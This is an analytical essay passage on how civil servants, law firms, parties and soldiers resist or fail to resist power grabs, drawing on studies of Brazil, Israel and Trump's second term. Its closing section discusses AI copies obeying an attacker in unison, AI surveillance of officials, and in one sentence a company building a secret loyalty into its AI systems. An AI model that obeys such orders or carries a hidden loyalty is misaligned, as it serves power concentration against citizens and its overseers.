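A larger experiment tested whether the workplace affects officials' willingness to resist. In *The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures*, Costa Silveira, Lotta and colleagues (2026) asked 2,481 Brazilian federal officials to judge six imaginary situations each, for a total of 14,886 judgements. In this conjoint experiment, the details of the situations varied at random so that the researchers could estimate how much each detail mattered. Officials were more willing to resist openly when they had their colleagues' support, a professional association's backing or a credible channel for raising concerns. They were less willing to resist silently when their colleagues disagreed with them.

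The channels and associations probably matter because resisting alone is dangerous. Costa Silveira told Stanford Social Innovation Review that even tenured officials can lose a managerial post for opposing their superiors. In her team's earlier interviews with 400 civil servants, people described threats and lawsuits from the government. Sharon Gilad, a political scientist who was not involved in the experiment, said that authoritarian populists take over a civil service by undermining or co-opting its unions, professional associations and oversight bodies. If she is right, a competent attacker will undermine whatever makes refusal safer before giving orders that people might refuse.

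Gilad had also studied officials facing a real threat. In January 2023 Israel's new government announced plans to weaken the Supreme Court and to replace career legal advisers in the ministries with political appointees. That February and March, Alon-Barkat, Gilad and colleagues surveyed 394 mid-level and senior officials from 27 ministries for *Career Civil Servants’ Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding*. They asked the officials how likely they would be to accept a similarly paid job outside the civil service, and whether they expected to speak up and work hard more or less in the next five years than before.

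Officials who saw the greatest threat to democracy were the most inclined to leave. Of those whose perception of threat was above the sample's midpoint, 36% expressed a strong intention to leave, compared with 20% of the rest. Only 17% expected to speak up, compared with 28% of the rest, and the figures for effort at work were the same. The officials who saw more threat expected the government to politicise promotions and ignore professional advice, and in interviews some described a threat to their whole identity as civil servants.

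This makes officials less reliable as defenders, because the most alarmed would be among the first to leave. The study cannot prove that alarm made officials want to leave, and its volunteers were more educated and more senior than the civil service as a whole. Asking officials directly whether the plan threatened democracy would have been politically sensitive, so the researchers instead relied mainly on what the officials' families and close friends thought.

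### Intentions and conduct

Officials risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would defy a minister. Costa Silveira and colleagues sent 296,048 invitations, but fewer than 1% of recipients completed the survey, and those who did may care unusually strongly about democracy. The team ran the survey in 2023, after Jair Bolsonaro had left the presidency, which made it easier for officials to answer honestly but also to say they would resist.

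In May 2024, about fifteen months after the survey, Alon-Barkat and colleagues checked whether people had done what they said. They wrote to the 50 participants who had left an email address, and 43 replied. Seven of the ten who had expressed a strong intention to leave had left or actively looked for another job, compared with only five of the 21 who had expressed a weak one. So intentions predicted conduct fairly well, but in a very small group and for an act that is legal and mostly private. The same may not hold for refusing an order, which an official may have to do in front of a superior and without another job to go to.

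Studies of how officials behaved under real governments are less encouraging. Alon-Barkat and colleagues review interviews and fieldwork by Story and colleagues in Brazil under Bolsonaro, and by Kucinskas and Zylan in the United States during Trump's first term. Both teams found that officials mostly withdrew and few actively resisted. The Brazilians kept quiet to protect themselves and because they thought speaking up would achieve nothing. Many of the Americans held back because they believed in political neutrality. A professional norm can therefore discourage resistance as well as motivate it, particularly if an attack on democratic limits looks like ordinary politics.

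### The American federal workforce since 2025

Donald Trump's second term is a much larger test of what officials can do against a president determined to control them. People disagree about whether it tests resistance to a power grab. Trump won an election, and American presidents have wide legal authority over federal staff. His lawyers rely on unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president all executive power and that laws protecting officials from dismissal are therefore often invalid.

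The US federal workforce had a net loss of about 10% in 2025, with 322,000 departures and 102,000 hirings, according to official figures cited in *The Trump Administration and the US Federal Government Workforce, One Year in* (Baehler, 2026). *Federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025. Deficit barely moved* (Rowland, 2026) reports a government watchdog's higher count of 11.3%. By August 2026, the net loss since the start of Trump's second term had reached about 280,000 people, or 12.1%, according to *‘Dumbsizing’* (Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh, 2026).

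Only 24,000 of the 322,000 departures in 2025 officially count as involuntary. Between 150,000 and 200,000 people accepted an offer to resign and stay on full pay for several months. Officials had made clear that those who declined might lose their jobs anyway, and Moynihan and colleagues argue that many resignations were coerced. Russell Vought, now Trump's budget director, had said in 2023 that he wanted civil servants to be "traumatically affected" and reluctant to go to work. Many people also left for ordinary reasons, since the workforce was old and many could retire. But a president who can persuade potential opponents to leave seldom has to dismiss them.

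The administration also removed people it expected to object. It dismissed more than a dozen lawyers who had worked on the criminal cases against Trump, then dozens of prosecutors and FBI agents who had handled cases about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Trump fired 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside departments. Lewis's *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* describes how Trump then removed the heads of the agencies that enforce civil-service law, including a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed staff. Her removal left the board with too few members to carry out its main duties.

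Other officials kept their jobs but lost their protection against dismissal. On his first day Trump revived a plan to reclassify posts that influence policy, so that their holders could be dismissed at will. His administration expected it to cover about 50,000 people. In June 2026 he signed an order placing the first 8,000 or so in the new category (Hsu, 2026, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*). Most were senior civil servants, such as programme managers and heads of regional offices, and the White House gave accountability as its reason (The News International, 2026, *Trump order removes civil service protections for 8,000 US workers*). By August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*).

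Unions, states and dismissed officials went to court. Baehler counted 165 cases about the workforce by mid-January 2026. The government was ahead in slightly more of them than its challengers were, a third were awaiting a ruling, and about 70% of the challengers' successes were temporary blocks. Three disputes had reached the Supreme Court, which each time let dismissals or layoffs go ahead while the litigation continued. Lewis thinks Trump gains from almost any result, because a favourable ruling confirms his power, a long case lets the change take effect in the meantime, and a defeat lets him tell supporters that he is fighting a corrupt system.

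Some later rulings favoured the officials. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, by an email that cited the president's constitutional powers. She says she was dismissed because of her father, James Comey, a former FBI director and longtime opponent of Trump. Judge Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, notes that Congress allows such prosecutors to be removed only for cause, with notice and a chance to respond. He ruled in her favour in October 2026. Bednar (2026), in *Can the Attorney General Remove Assistant U.S. Attorneys at Will?*, says the decision held that the Constitution does not override this protection. The department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

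In June a federal appeals court took the rare step of agreeing to have all its judges hear another challenge to dismissals on the same constitutional grounds (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October a judge stopped the Agriculture Department from moving about 2,600 staff while a lawsuit proceeds (Heckman 2026, *A judge just put USDA’s employee relocation plans on ice*). So the law gives officials some means of resisting, but it can be slow. Comey waited fifteen months for her ruling while somebody else handled her cases.

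Officials had more success when the government found that it could not do without them. The Energy Department dismissed about 300 people from the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, but reversed the decision a day later after members of Congress objected. The Agriculture Department hurriedly tried to rehire staff who were managing a bird flu outbreak. Baehler cites a Brookings Institution count of more than 25,000 dismissals that agencies later tried to undo. The president wanted nuclear weapons and affordable eggs, but not independent inspectors general or the US Agency for International Development, which lost 92% of its staff. Officials have leverage when an attacker needs their work, and he may have little need for those whose job is to check him.

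Prosecutors are an intermediate case, because a president who wants to use the courts against opponents needs lawyers. Six prosecutors in Minnesota resigned after superiors asked them to investigate the widow of a protester whom immigration agents had shot dead, and said nobody would investigate the shooting itself. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found that departures across the government have returned to about their usual rate in 2026, but lawyers are quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025. The Justice Department has struggled to fill its vacancies. The resignations have made its work harder, but they have not stopped the policies that prompted them.

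Lewis concludes that President Trump has succeeded in "uprooting, disrupting, and cowing federal employees", whatever the courts eventually decide. Baehler judges that Trump is still some way from making the civil service an instrument of his personal will. These conclusions are compatible, and neither suggests that officials acting alone could have prevented most of what happened.

### The democratic objection

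Critics of the civil service regard much of this resistance as a small seizure of power, because officials who delay or withhold work on a policy they dislike are making a decision that nobody elected them to make. In the America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp*, James Sherk, who worked on domestic policy in the White House during Trump's first term, argues that voters who dislike a cabinet secretary can vote against the president who appointed him, but have no remedy against a career official. Presidents appoint fewer than 3,800 of about 2.2 million civilian staff, and the rest stay on whoever wins.

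Sherk gathered accounts from Trump's appointees. Some said that lawyers at the Labor Department claimed to need a year to draft a regulation that a competent private lawyer could have drafted in three weeks. Others said that civil-rights lawyers at the Justice Department refused to work on a discrimination case against Yale University. Sherk accepts that in most agencies, faithful public servants were a majority or close to it. The career staff might describe the same events differently, and what an appointee remembers as obstruction may have been honest advice that a plan was illegal. Lewis adds that resistance in the first term came just as often from people Trump had chosen himself. Job protection cannot explain their resistance, because Trump could dismiss them at any time.

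The objection doesn't depend on Sherk's stories, though. The same methods slow down lawful and unlawful orders alike, and while researchers in most experiments decide in advance which orders are undemocratic, real officials must decide for themselves. In the Israeli study, religiosity and gender accounted for almost half the variation in how threatened officials thought democracy was, and both also predict how Israelis judged the government's plan. Officials who believe they are saving democracy may therefore be reacting partly to their side's election loss.

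The objection is strongest against hidden resistance, such as quietly losing a file, because the official alone decides whether she is right. If she refuses openly, or resigns and explains why, judges, legislators and voters can decide that. This is a good reason to prefer credible channels, which Costa Silveira and colleagues found encourage open resistance, to the shirking that many of Brazil's treasury lawyers were prepared to do.

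Relying on officials to refuse unlawful orders leaves open who decides whether an order is lawful. An executive order issued by Trump makes the president's and attorney general's interpretation of the law binding on everyone in the executive branch. Under that rule, an official who refuses an instruction because she thinks it is illegal is disobedient by definition. Supporters would say this keeps responsibility with someone voters can remove. But a president attempting a power grab could use the same rule to declare it lawful, and officials would have to wait for a court to contradict him.

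Covert resistance can also provoke a purge that ends it. Trump left office in 2021 frustrated by opposition inside his government, and his allies spent the next four years planning how to overcome it. Sherk recommended making officials who influence policy dismissible at will, and Trump did so in his second term.

### Acting before the purge

Officials are most likely to block a sudden power grab. Kapp had no time to replace the civil servants he found in the ministries, and Yoon had to rely on the soldiers he already had. A president who proceeds over several years can fill posts with loyalists, wait for opponents to retire and intimidate the rest before giving an order they would have refused. A slow executive coup also gives opposition politicians more time to organize, however, and Péter Magyar was able to build a following in Hungary.

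Job protection helps only if it keeps people in their posts while their refusal to cooperate could still make a difference. If a court reinstates a prosecutor after the election she might have protected, she is compensated, but the ruling comes too late to protect the election. Temporary orders blocking a dismissal can therefore be more valuable than final victories, which is why the Supreme Court's willingness to let dismissals proceed during litigation mattered so much.

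A purge is also likely to leave an attacker short of staff, which matters as long as he needs people to do the work. He can empty an office much faster than he can fill it with loyalists who know the job, and new recruits may not stay. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that grew fastest under Trump, had lost three in ten of its new officers by August 2026, according to Haddad's figures. While such gaps last, the remaining staff are harder to replace, and their refusal would do more damage if enough of them refused at the same time.

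## Why groups that would all lose often fail to act together

People who would all lose from a power grab may still fail to resist it together, either because each would rather leave the work to others or because each is willing to act but doubts that the others will.

The economist Mancur Olson described the free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group's success benefits every member, they gain whether or not they helped. Suppose a government imposes an unlawful charge of $1 million on each of 100 companies, and a lawsuit costing $10 million would certainly end it. Together the companies would save $100 million, but none would spend $10 million to save $1 million, and each would hope the others paid. Olson expected large groups to have more trouble than small ones, since each member's share of the benefit is smaller. If one company had $15 million at stake,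 it would sue even if it had to pay the full cost, and the others would benefit without paying. Otherwise the group needs what Olson called selective incentives, which reward only the members who contribute. For example, a trade association might give legal advice only to companies that pay their dues.

In a coordination problem, each person would act if they were sure that the others would, but nobody is sure. Suppose a minister orders 100 election officials to falsify returns, and he can replace ten of them but not sixty. Every official would willingly refuse alongside sixty colleagues, but nobody wants to be one of only ten who refuse. The officials would refuse without being paid if they knew that enough of their colleagues would too. This may be why support from colleagues made such a difference to the Brazilian officials in the experiment by Costa Silveira et al.

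The problems differ in how people respond to news that others are about to act. The election officials would become more willing to refuse, while a company that heard its competitors had already paid for the lawsuit would not contribute.

### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, asked why a ruler would respect citizens' rights. He argued that rulers do so when it is in their interest, because citizens would otherwise unite against them. In his game, a ruler faces two groups and can abuse either or both. Each group gives something up to resist, and resistance succeeds only if both take part.

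Suppose merchants and farmers each have property worth 10. The ruler seizes 4 from each group, and resisting costs a group 1. (These figures are illustrative, not Weingast's.) If both groups submit, each has 6 left. If both resist, they recover their property and each has 9. A group that resists alone fails and has 5.

Both outcomes are stable. If the merchants expect the farmers to submit, they will submit too, since 6 is better than 5. If they expect the farmers to resist, they will resist, since 9 is better than 6. The same two groups, with the same interests and strength, can therefore live under a ruler who robs them or under one who doesn't dare to. A ruler who expects them to resist together leaves them alone, so there may be no resistance in a country where limits on the ruler work well.

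A shrewder ruler would rob only the farmers.

| After a seizure from the farmers | Merchants have | Farmers have |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups submit | 10 | 6 |
| Only the farmers resist | 10 | 5 |
| Only the merchants resist | 9 | 6 |
| Both groups resist | 9 | 9 |

The merchants now do better by staying out of it, whatever the farmers do. The farmers know this and submit.

The merchants have a selfish reason to help only if they might be next. Suppose there will be another seizure later, and the farmers will help the merchants then only if the merchants help them now. Helping costs the merchants 1 today. The farmers' help would later leave them with 9 instead of 6, a gain of 3, so helping is worthwhile if they think their chance of being next is above one in three. A bribe raises that threshold. If the ruler gives the merchants 1 of the 4 units he took, helping the farmers costs them 2,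 and the chance has to be above two in three. If he gives them 2 units, they would break even only if they were certain to be next. The farmers will help in return only if they may need help again, so the arrangement works best when nobody knows which seizure will be the last.

The merchants have more reason to resist a permanent power grab than an ordinary seizure, because afterwards the ruler could take from them as often as he liked and the farmers could no longer help them. This holds only if the merchants realise that it is their last chance to resist, so the ruler has a strong reason to make the power grab look like another ordinary seizure.

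Supporters also have to believe that the leader will keep paying them, and broken promises undid alliances in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008), a leader can win his supporters' trust by giving them a way to act together against him if he cheats one of them. A ruler whom nobody can remove cannot reassure his supporters this way.

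### Agreeing on what counts as abuse

Even groups that want to help each other may disagree about whether the ruler has done anything wrong. The merchants might think the farmers had been paying too little tax. A constitution can help by publicly setting limits on the ruler before anyone knows which group will need them. It can't enforce those limits itself, but if each group expects the other to resist when the ruler breaks them, resisting is safer for both.

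Weingast applies this to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II punished the Whigs, who had tried to keep his Catholic brother James from inheriting the throne, and the Tories mostly helped him. After becoming king in 1685, James removed many Tories from office for opposing his religious policy. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The two parties still disagreed about a great deal, but the Declaration of Rights of 1689 gave them a common list of things a monarch must not do, such as levying taxes without Parliament's consent.

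A public rule can also coordinate people inside the government. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that when human rights laws are common knowledge (everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does), officials can better predict whether their colleagues will carry out an abusive order. Publicising such laws can therefore help restrain a government. Rules outside a constitution can also serve this purpose. Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr (2023) propose that Islamic law, which covers much more of life than Western law, made a ruler's abuses easier for citizens to identify. They suggest this is why Islamic thinkers did not develop a comparable tradition of arguing for institutional checks.

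A clear line also shows the ruler how far he can go. Hugo Chávez won voters' approval for a new constitution in 1999, his first year in office, and many of his later steps were legal or arguably legal under it. Opponents who have agreed to resist only an obvious breach may never act against such a ruler.

### How a minority of soldiers can defeat the rest

A military coup is a coordination problem that people have to solve in a few hours. Singh's *Seizing Power*, the book behind Davidson's account of coups, argues that coordination determines who wins, rather than which side is stronger or which side more of the army prefers. It draws on a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviews with officers who had lived through coup attempts. Most of the officers said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, according to War on the Rocks' *When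 the world's at stake*, a review of the book. They felt that their own interests and their duty to their soldiers required them to join the likely winner.

An officer with a single battalion probably can't change the outcome of a rebellion, but the side he chooses can determine whether he ends up with the winners or is executed. Ten rebel battalions can therefore defeat 90 whose commanders all disapprove of the rebellion, provided each of those commanders expects most of the others to stand aside.

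Plotters therefore try to make their success look settled. Singh calls this "making a fact", and a review in Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. A radio station is a valuable target because a broadcast reaches every commander at once, and each knows the others have heard it too. Sending each of them the same message privately would be much less effective. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh took this point from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge.

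In August 1991 the men who tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they had formal control of nearly all the country's armed force. But on the coup's first evening, state television showed their spokesman's hands trembling at a press conference and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, denouncing them from the top of a tank. Their victory no longer looked certain. Some units went over to Yeltsin, and the coup collapsed within three days.

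Defenders can also use broadcasts to coordinate. During Turkey's attempted coup of July 2016, soldiers made a presenter on state television read out their announcement. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan answered by video call on a private channel, which the soldiers had left on air, and urged people to go out into the streets. The coup had failed by morning. Erdoğan then used emergency powers to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees, so defeating the coup made it easier for him to concentrate power himself.

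Singh's evidence does not rule out the battle theory. Coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, which he attributes to their being better able to shape what other officers expect, but generals also command more troops. Officers' accounts may also be unreliable, since a man who backed a coup out of conviction might later say he was only protecting his soldiers. Expectations probably matter most when the outcome is in doubt, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how hard it is for participants to judge a coup's chances while it is happening.

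### Law firms that settled and law firms that sued

Large American law firms should be unusually good at resisting a government because they have money, expertise and regular experience in court. Between February and April 2025, President Trump took action against several firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, as the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* describes. The disclosure requirement was especially dangerous to the firms because clients with federal contracts could easily move to another firm.

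Four of the five firms that received full executive orders sued (Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey). The fifth, Paul Weiss, settled on 20 March, a few days after its order, by promising $40 million of free legal work and other changes. Eight more firms then settled before Trump issued any order against them, five of them on a single day in April (*Trump reaches deals with 5 law firms*, 2025). The nine firms that settled promised a total of $940 million of free work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before Bowing Out of Court Fight* (2026).

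The firms that sued all won. The first final ruling came on 2 May 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) called the order against Perkins Coie an "unprecedented attack" on the independence of lawyers. By late June, when the court ruled in *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every judge who had considered one of these orders had permanently blocked it in full.

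It would be hard to call the firms simply partisan. WilmerHale had sued the Obama administration at least 125 times and the first Trump administration at least 45 times, according to the same court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the order against that firm. The government did not dispute these figures.

In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals, then changed its mind, and the appeals court let it continue. At the hearing on 14 May, its lawyer mainly argued that judges have no authority to review the president's decisions on security clearances. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reported that he made little progress. The firms were still waiting for a ruling in late July, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*.

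### Why the firms did not act together

Paul Weiss had a plausible case for settling. Brad Karp, then its chairman, told colleagues that the firm had hoped other firms would support it, but some had instead tried to take its clients and lawyers. He thought clients would leave a firm that the government treated as an enemy, even if a judge blocked the order. Settling was also cheap. The firm agreed to do $40 million of work, which over a four-year presidency is $10 million a year, less than half a percent of its 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion.

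The other firms were in the position of Weingast's merchants. An order against a competitor did them no harm and might bring them its clients, so each firm had a reason to stay quiet until it was targeted itself. In April 2025 more than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but none of the twenty with the highest revenue did. On Olson's account, the largest members of a group should carry most of the burden because they have the most to gain. But the largest law firms also had the most to lose from retaliation, and smaller firms spoke up instead. Other firms supported the four again on appeal, in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Firms* (2026).

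A court made joint resistance less necessary. In Weingast's game a group that resists alone always loses, but a single law firm could win a lawsuit. Strom (2026), in *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*, found that Trump had not targeted another law firm since the judges ruled. So four firms paid for lawsuits that protected the whole profession, including firms that had done nothing. Each sued because it had an order of its own to overturn.

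Four of the five firms with orders sued, while the eight that settled without one faced only a threat. A written order gives a judge something to strike down, and a firm that has already been harmed has less to lose by fighting. But the numbers are small, and the firms differed in other ways. Those that sued were known mainly for litigation, whereas several that settled earned much of their money from corporate deals that need regulators' approval.

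It is less clear whether settling was a mistake. More than 260 lawyers left Paul Weiss in the year after its deal, 70% more than in the previous year, though not all of them left because of it. But the legal commentator David Lat said the firms that settled had not fared so badly. Masnick (2026) reports and disputes this view in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*. Nobody seems sure how much of the promised work the firms have done.

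But settling did not protect the firms for good. The deals were unwritten, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over*, so the firms had little protection if Trump changed his mind. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed 14 firms, including all nine that had settled, for documents about the deals and related matters. People familiar with the dispute said that if a firm that had settled challenged its subpoena, it might provoke the executive order it had made a deal to avoid (the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump Administration Subpoenas Law Firms, Escalating Pressure Campaign*).

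The subpoenas arose from a lawsuit by the American Bar Association, which is trying to stop what it calls a policy of intimidating law firms. An association can overcome the free-rider problem by suing on behalf of members who would not sue alone. Some lawyers suspect that the department wants the firms to press the association to drop its case, which would turn members against the association that represents them.

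Trump lost in court but still got some of what he wanted. A president who wants fewer legal challenges doesn't need to win these cases if enough firms stay away. A lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center told a court that large firms which usually worked with the centre had stopped taking new cases because of "messaging from the White House". Some large firms, including Gibson Dunn and Quinn Emanuel, have continued to take cases against the administration, and smaller groups have tried to fill the gaps. Eighteen scholars told the appeals court that leaders in autocracies and declining democracies use similar tactics against lawyers to weaken their opponents, according to the States United Democracy Center's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026).

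### Companies that resist and companies that take favours

Most companies have fewer means of fighting a government than law firms do, and more to gain from its favour. In *Betting on Hitler* (2008), Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth found that about one in seven companies on the Berlin stock exchange, including many of the largest, had connections to the Nazi party. Between January and March 1933, as Hitler became chancellor and began dismantling democracy, these companies' shares outperformed others by 5 to 8%. Investors evidently expected the new government to favour companies connected to it. The study shows that some owners gained from a power grab even as it destroyed the rules that protected everyone, though it doesn't show that these companies brought Hitler to power.

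Eva Bellin's *Contingent Democrats* (2000) argues that business owners' support for democracy in countries that industrialised late depends on how much their profits rely on the state and how much they fear the poor. In Brazil many business leaders supported the military coup of 1964, partly because they feared the left. By the late 1970s that fear had faded, and many of them resented the growth of state-owned companies and their own lack of influence over policy. In 1978 eight prominent industrialists publicly called for a return to democracy.

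Business resistance can also turn into a power grab. In April 2002 Pedro Carmona, the head of Venezuela's main business federation, took over as president after military officers removed Chávez. He dissolved the legislature and the supreme court, lost the support of much of the army and the public, and fell within two days. Carmona and his allies had strong reasons to oppose Chávez, but respect for limits on power was not one of them.

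### Parties that protect their leader

A president's own party is often better placed to stop him than the opposition is, because he needs its votes. Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright argue in *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024) that this check is weak in parties that exist mainly to advance their leader's career, and they find that democracy is more likely to erode under the leaders of such parties. Senior members usually owe their positions to the leader and have no following of their own, so they would lose power if he did. Politicians who want unlimited power may also be more likely to found parties they can control, which could explain part of the link between these parties and democratic erosion.

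When Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, 18 lawmakers from his own party helped vote it down that night. Removing him from office was harder. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and the opposition and its allies had 192. Impeachment votes are secret, which should have protected anyone in Yoon's party who wanted him gone. But the party boycotted the vote on 7 December 2024, so anyone who stayed to cast a ballot was conspicuous. Only three of its 108 lawmakers did, which left the attempt short of a quorum.

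A week later, after large protests and a defiant speech by Yoon, the party let its members vote while officially opposing impeachment. The motion passed by 204 votes to 85. At least 12 of the party's lawmakers must have voted for it, without having to disclose their votes.

### When joint resistance is likely

It helped the South Korean lawmakers that Yoon had declared martial law on television, so nobody could claim not to have noticed. The law firms also faced a visible breach, because Trump stated openly in the orders that he was punishing them for their past work. David McGowan, a law professor quoted by Strom, doubts that the orders directly change how judges rule in other cases, but considers them a strong example of what the administration is willing to do. By contrast, when the Justice Department later subpoenaed Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, it said it was investigating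 whether he had lied to Congress, and a judge had to infer that the real purpose was to punish him over interest rates. An attacker who learns from the law-firm cases will give a respectable reason for each step, and a company that builds a secret loyalty into its AI systems would give its opponents no visible breach until it made use of that loyalty.

Yoon also threatened nearly every politician at once. His martial-law decree banned the activities of all political parties, including his own, and an official later testified that the leader of Yoon's party was on a list of people to arrest. Trump confronted law firms one by one, which let the rest hope to escape. Opponents can counter this tactic only by treating an attack on one of them as an attack on all. For example, competitors might promise not to take each other's clients while a dispute lasts.

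The first people to resist usually take the greatest risk. If a government can punish at most ten people, it can punish everyone in a group of ten who refuse an order, but only a tenth of a group of 100. Protection therefore helps most when it covers the first few, since those who join later are safer anyway. A secret ballot protects lawmakers in this way, and a legal defence fund or a promise of another job could partly protect officials. The protection has to be in place beforehand, because someone deciding whether to go first cannot rely on a fund that people might set up later.

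More time can also help groups act together, but that depends mainly on how they use it. All nine settlements came within about three weeks, the last one three weeks before the first final ruling. The firms that settled might have waited if they had known how completely the others would win. But a judge had temporarily blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie eight days before Paul Weiss settled, so they already had reason to think the orders were unlawful. They lacked confidence that their clients and competitors would stand by them, and a few more weeks might not have changed that.

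In a military coup, officers, lawmakers and broadcasters may have only a few hours to respond, so they need to agree in advance on which acts they would all refuse to accept and who would go on air to say so.

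## How AI could weaken these defenders

The argument's fourth premise is that AI does not weaken the defenders more than it helps them. One way AI could help an attacker is by letting him do without people he would otherwise need.

### Fewer people to refuse or talk

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor who had maintained computer systems for the US National Security Agency. Two months later the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it would cut about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automate their work. Alexander was protecting surveillance programmes he considered lawful, but anyone with a secret has the same reason to automate the work of people who could leak it.

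Suppose a plot fails if even one helper refuses or leaks, and each helper independently has a 1% chance of doing so. A plot that needs 1,000 helpers then has about a 0.004% chance of avoiding any refusal or leak, compared with about 37% for one that needs 100 and 90% for one that needs ten. To have the same chance with 1,000 helpers as with ten, the attacker would need each helper to be about a hundredth as likely to refuse or leak.

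People's decisions are not really independent, though. An attacker picks helpers he trusts. Soldiers do what they expect other soldiers to do, so one refusal can lead to many, or everyone may obey because nobody has refused yet. Helpers also respond to the same facts. Suppose there is an even chance that the plan looks legitimate, in which case nobody objects, and an even chance that it looks criminal, in which case each helper has a 2% chance of refusing or leaking. The average risk per helper is still 1%, but the plot with 1,000 helpers now succeeds half the time. Cutting the number to ten raises that to 91%, a smaller gain than if helpers decided independently. An attacker who can make his orders look lawful, as a president often can, therefore gains less from shedding helpers than one whose plan is obviously criminal.

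Copies of a single AI model are much less independent than people. If one copy obeys an attacker's order, a thousand others given the same order will probably obey too, so the attacker takes roughly one risk of refusal instead of a thousand. He can also test the order in private first, whereas a general who sounds out a colonel risks arrest. Developers may train models to refuse such orders, but refusal then depends on a few people's decisions about training instead of on thousands of people each deciding for themselves.

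Armed forces have already automated some of their work. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing video, can now do work that once took 2,000. If each person had an independent 1% chance of refusing or leaking, somebody in a team of 2,000 would almost certainly do so, but the chance would be only 18% in a team of 20. An AI-controlled F-16 has fought human pilots in mock dogfights, and by 2025 the Defense Department had detailed procedures for developing autonomous lethal weapons. But people still arm, repair and direct these machines, and no army has come close to replacing the soldiers needed to hold a parliament building or face a crowd.

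AI is closer to replacing people who work at computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed without help 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They were much better at some jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. On tasks of four to eight hours, people had to step in during more than half of the successful attempts, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Work in a tax office is not much like AI research, but a success rate that doubled in seven months gives officials little reason to assume that their own work is safe.

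Partial automation might strengthen the people who remain. If AI does nine-tenths of a ministry's work and people must do the rest, the attacker still needs those people, and each one who refuses to cooperate would disrupt more of the work than before. But a small group would be easier to choose, watch and reward. They would lose their leverage only when AI could do the last essential jobs as well.

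### Closer control of the officials who stay

Presidents have never fully controlled the American civil service, whatever their legal authority. Rozenshtein, a law professor, saw this while working as a junior lawyer in the Justice Department. The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and nobody at the top knows what most of them are doing. Officials can delay an order or interpret it narrowly without anyone noticing. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, after a career in the army, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened.

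Rozenshtein expects AI to change this. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could compare every memo and draft rule with his likely wishes, including on subjects he has never considered. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, set up to cut federal spending, used an AI model to sort replies to an email offering employees the chance to resign. It later asked employees what they had accomplished that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same technology could be used to look for signs of disloyalty. Officials would then find it hard to get away with quiet delay, which many of Brazil's treasury lawyers said they were willing to try, though they could still refuse openly or resign.

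AI could also weaken defenders outside government by making the government more capable. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack staff, and Davidson and colleagues warn that cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws selectively against opponents. A business owner considering funding an opposition campaign would have to consider whether officials could find violations in her past tax returns and building permits.

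Governments already use AI for many tasks, though the number of uses is a poor guide to their importance. Rozenshtein reports that the US government's uses of generative AI increased ninefold in a year, and that FBI algorithms assess thousands of calls to the bureau's tip line every day. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six state systems, including licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. It found that, in both democracies and autocracies, staff followed the rules for using a system so poorly that human oversight of it was meaningless. Officials can therefore keep their jobs and a formal duty to check the system without restraining anybody.

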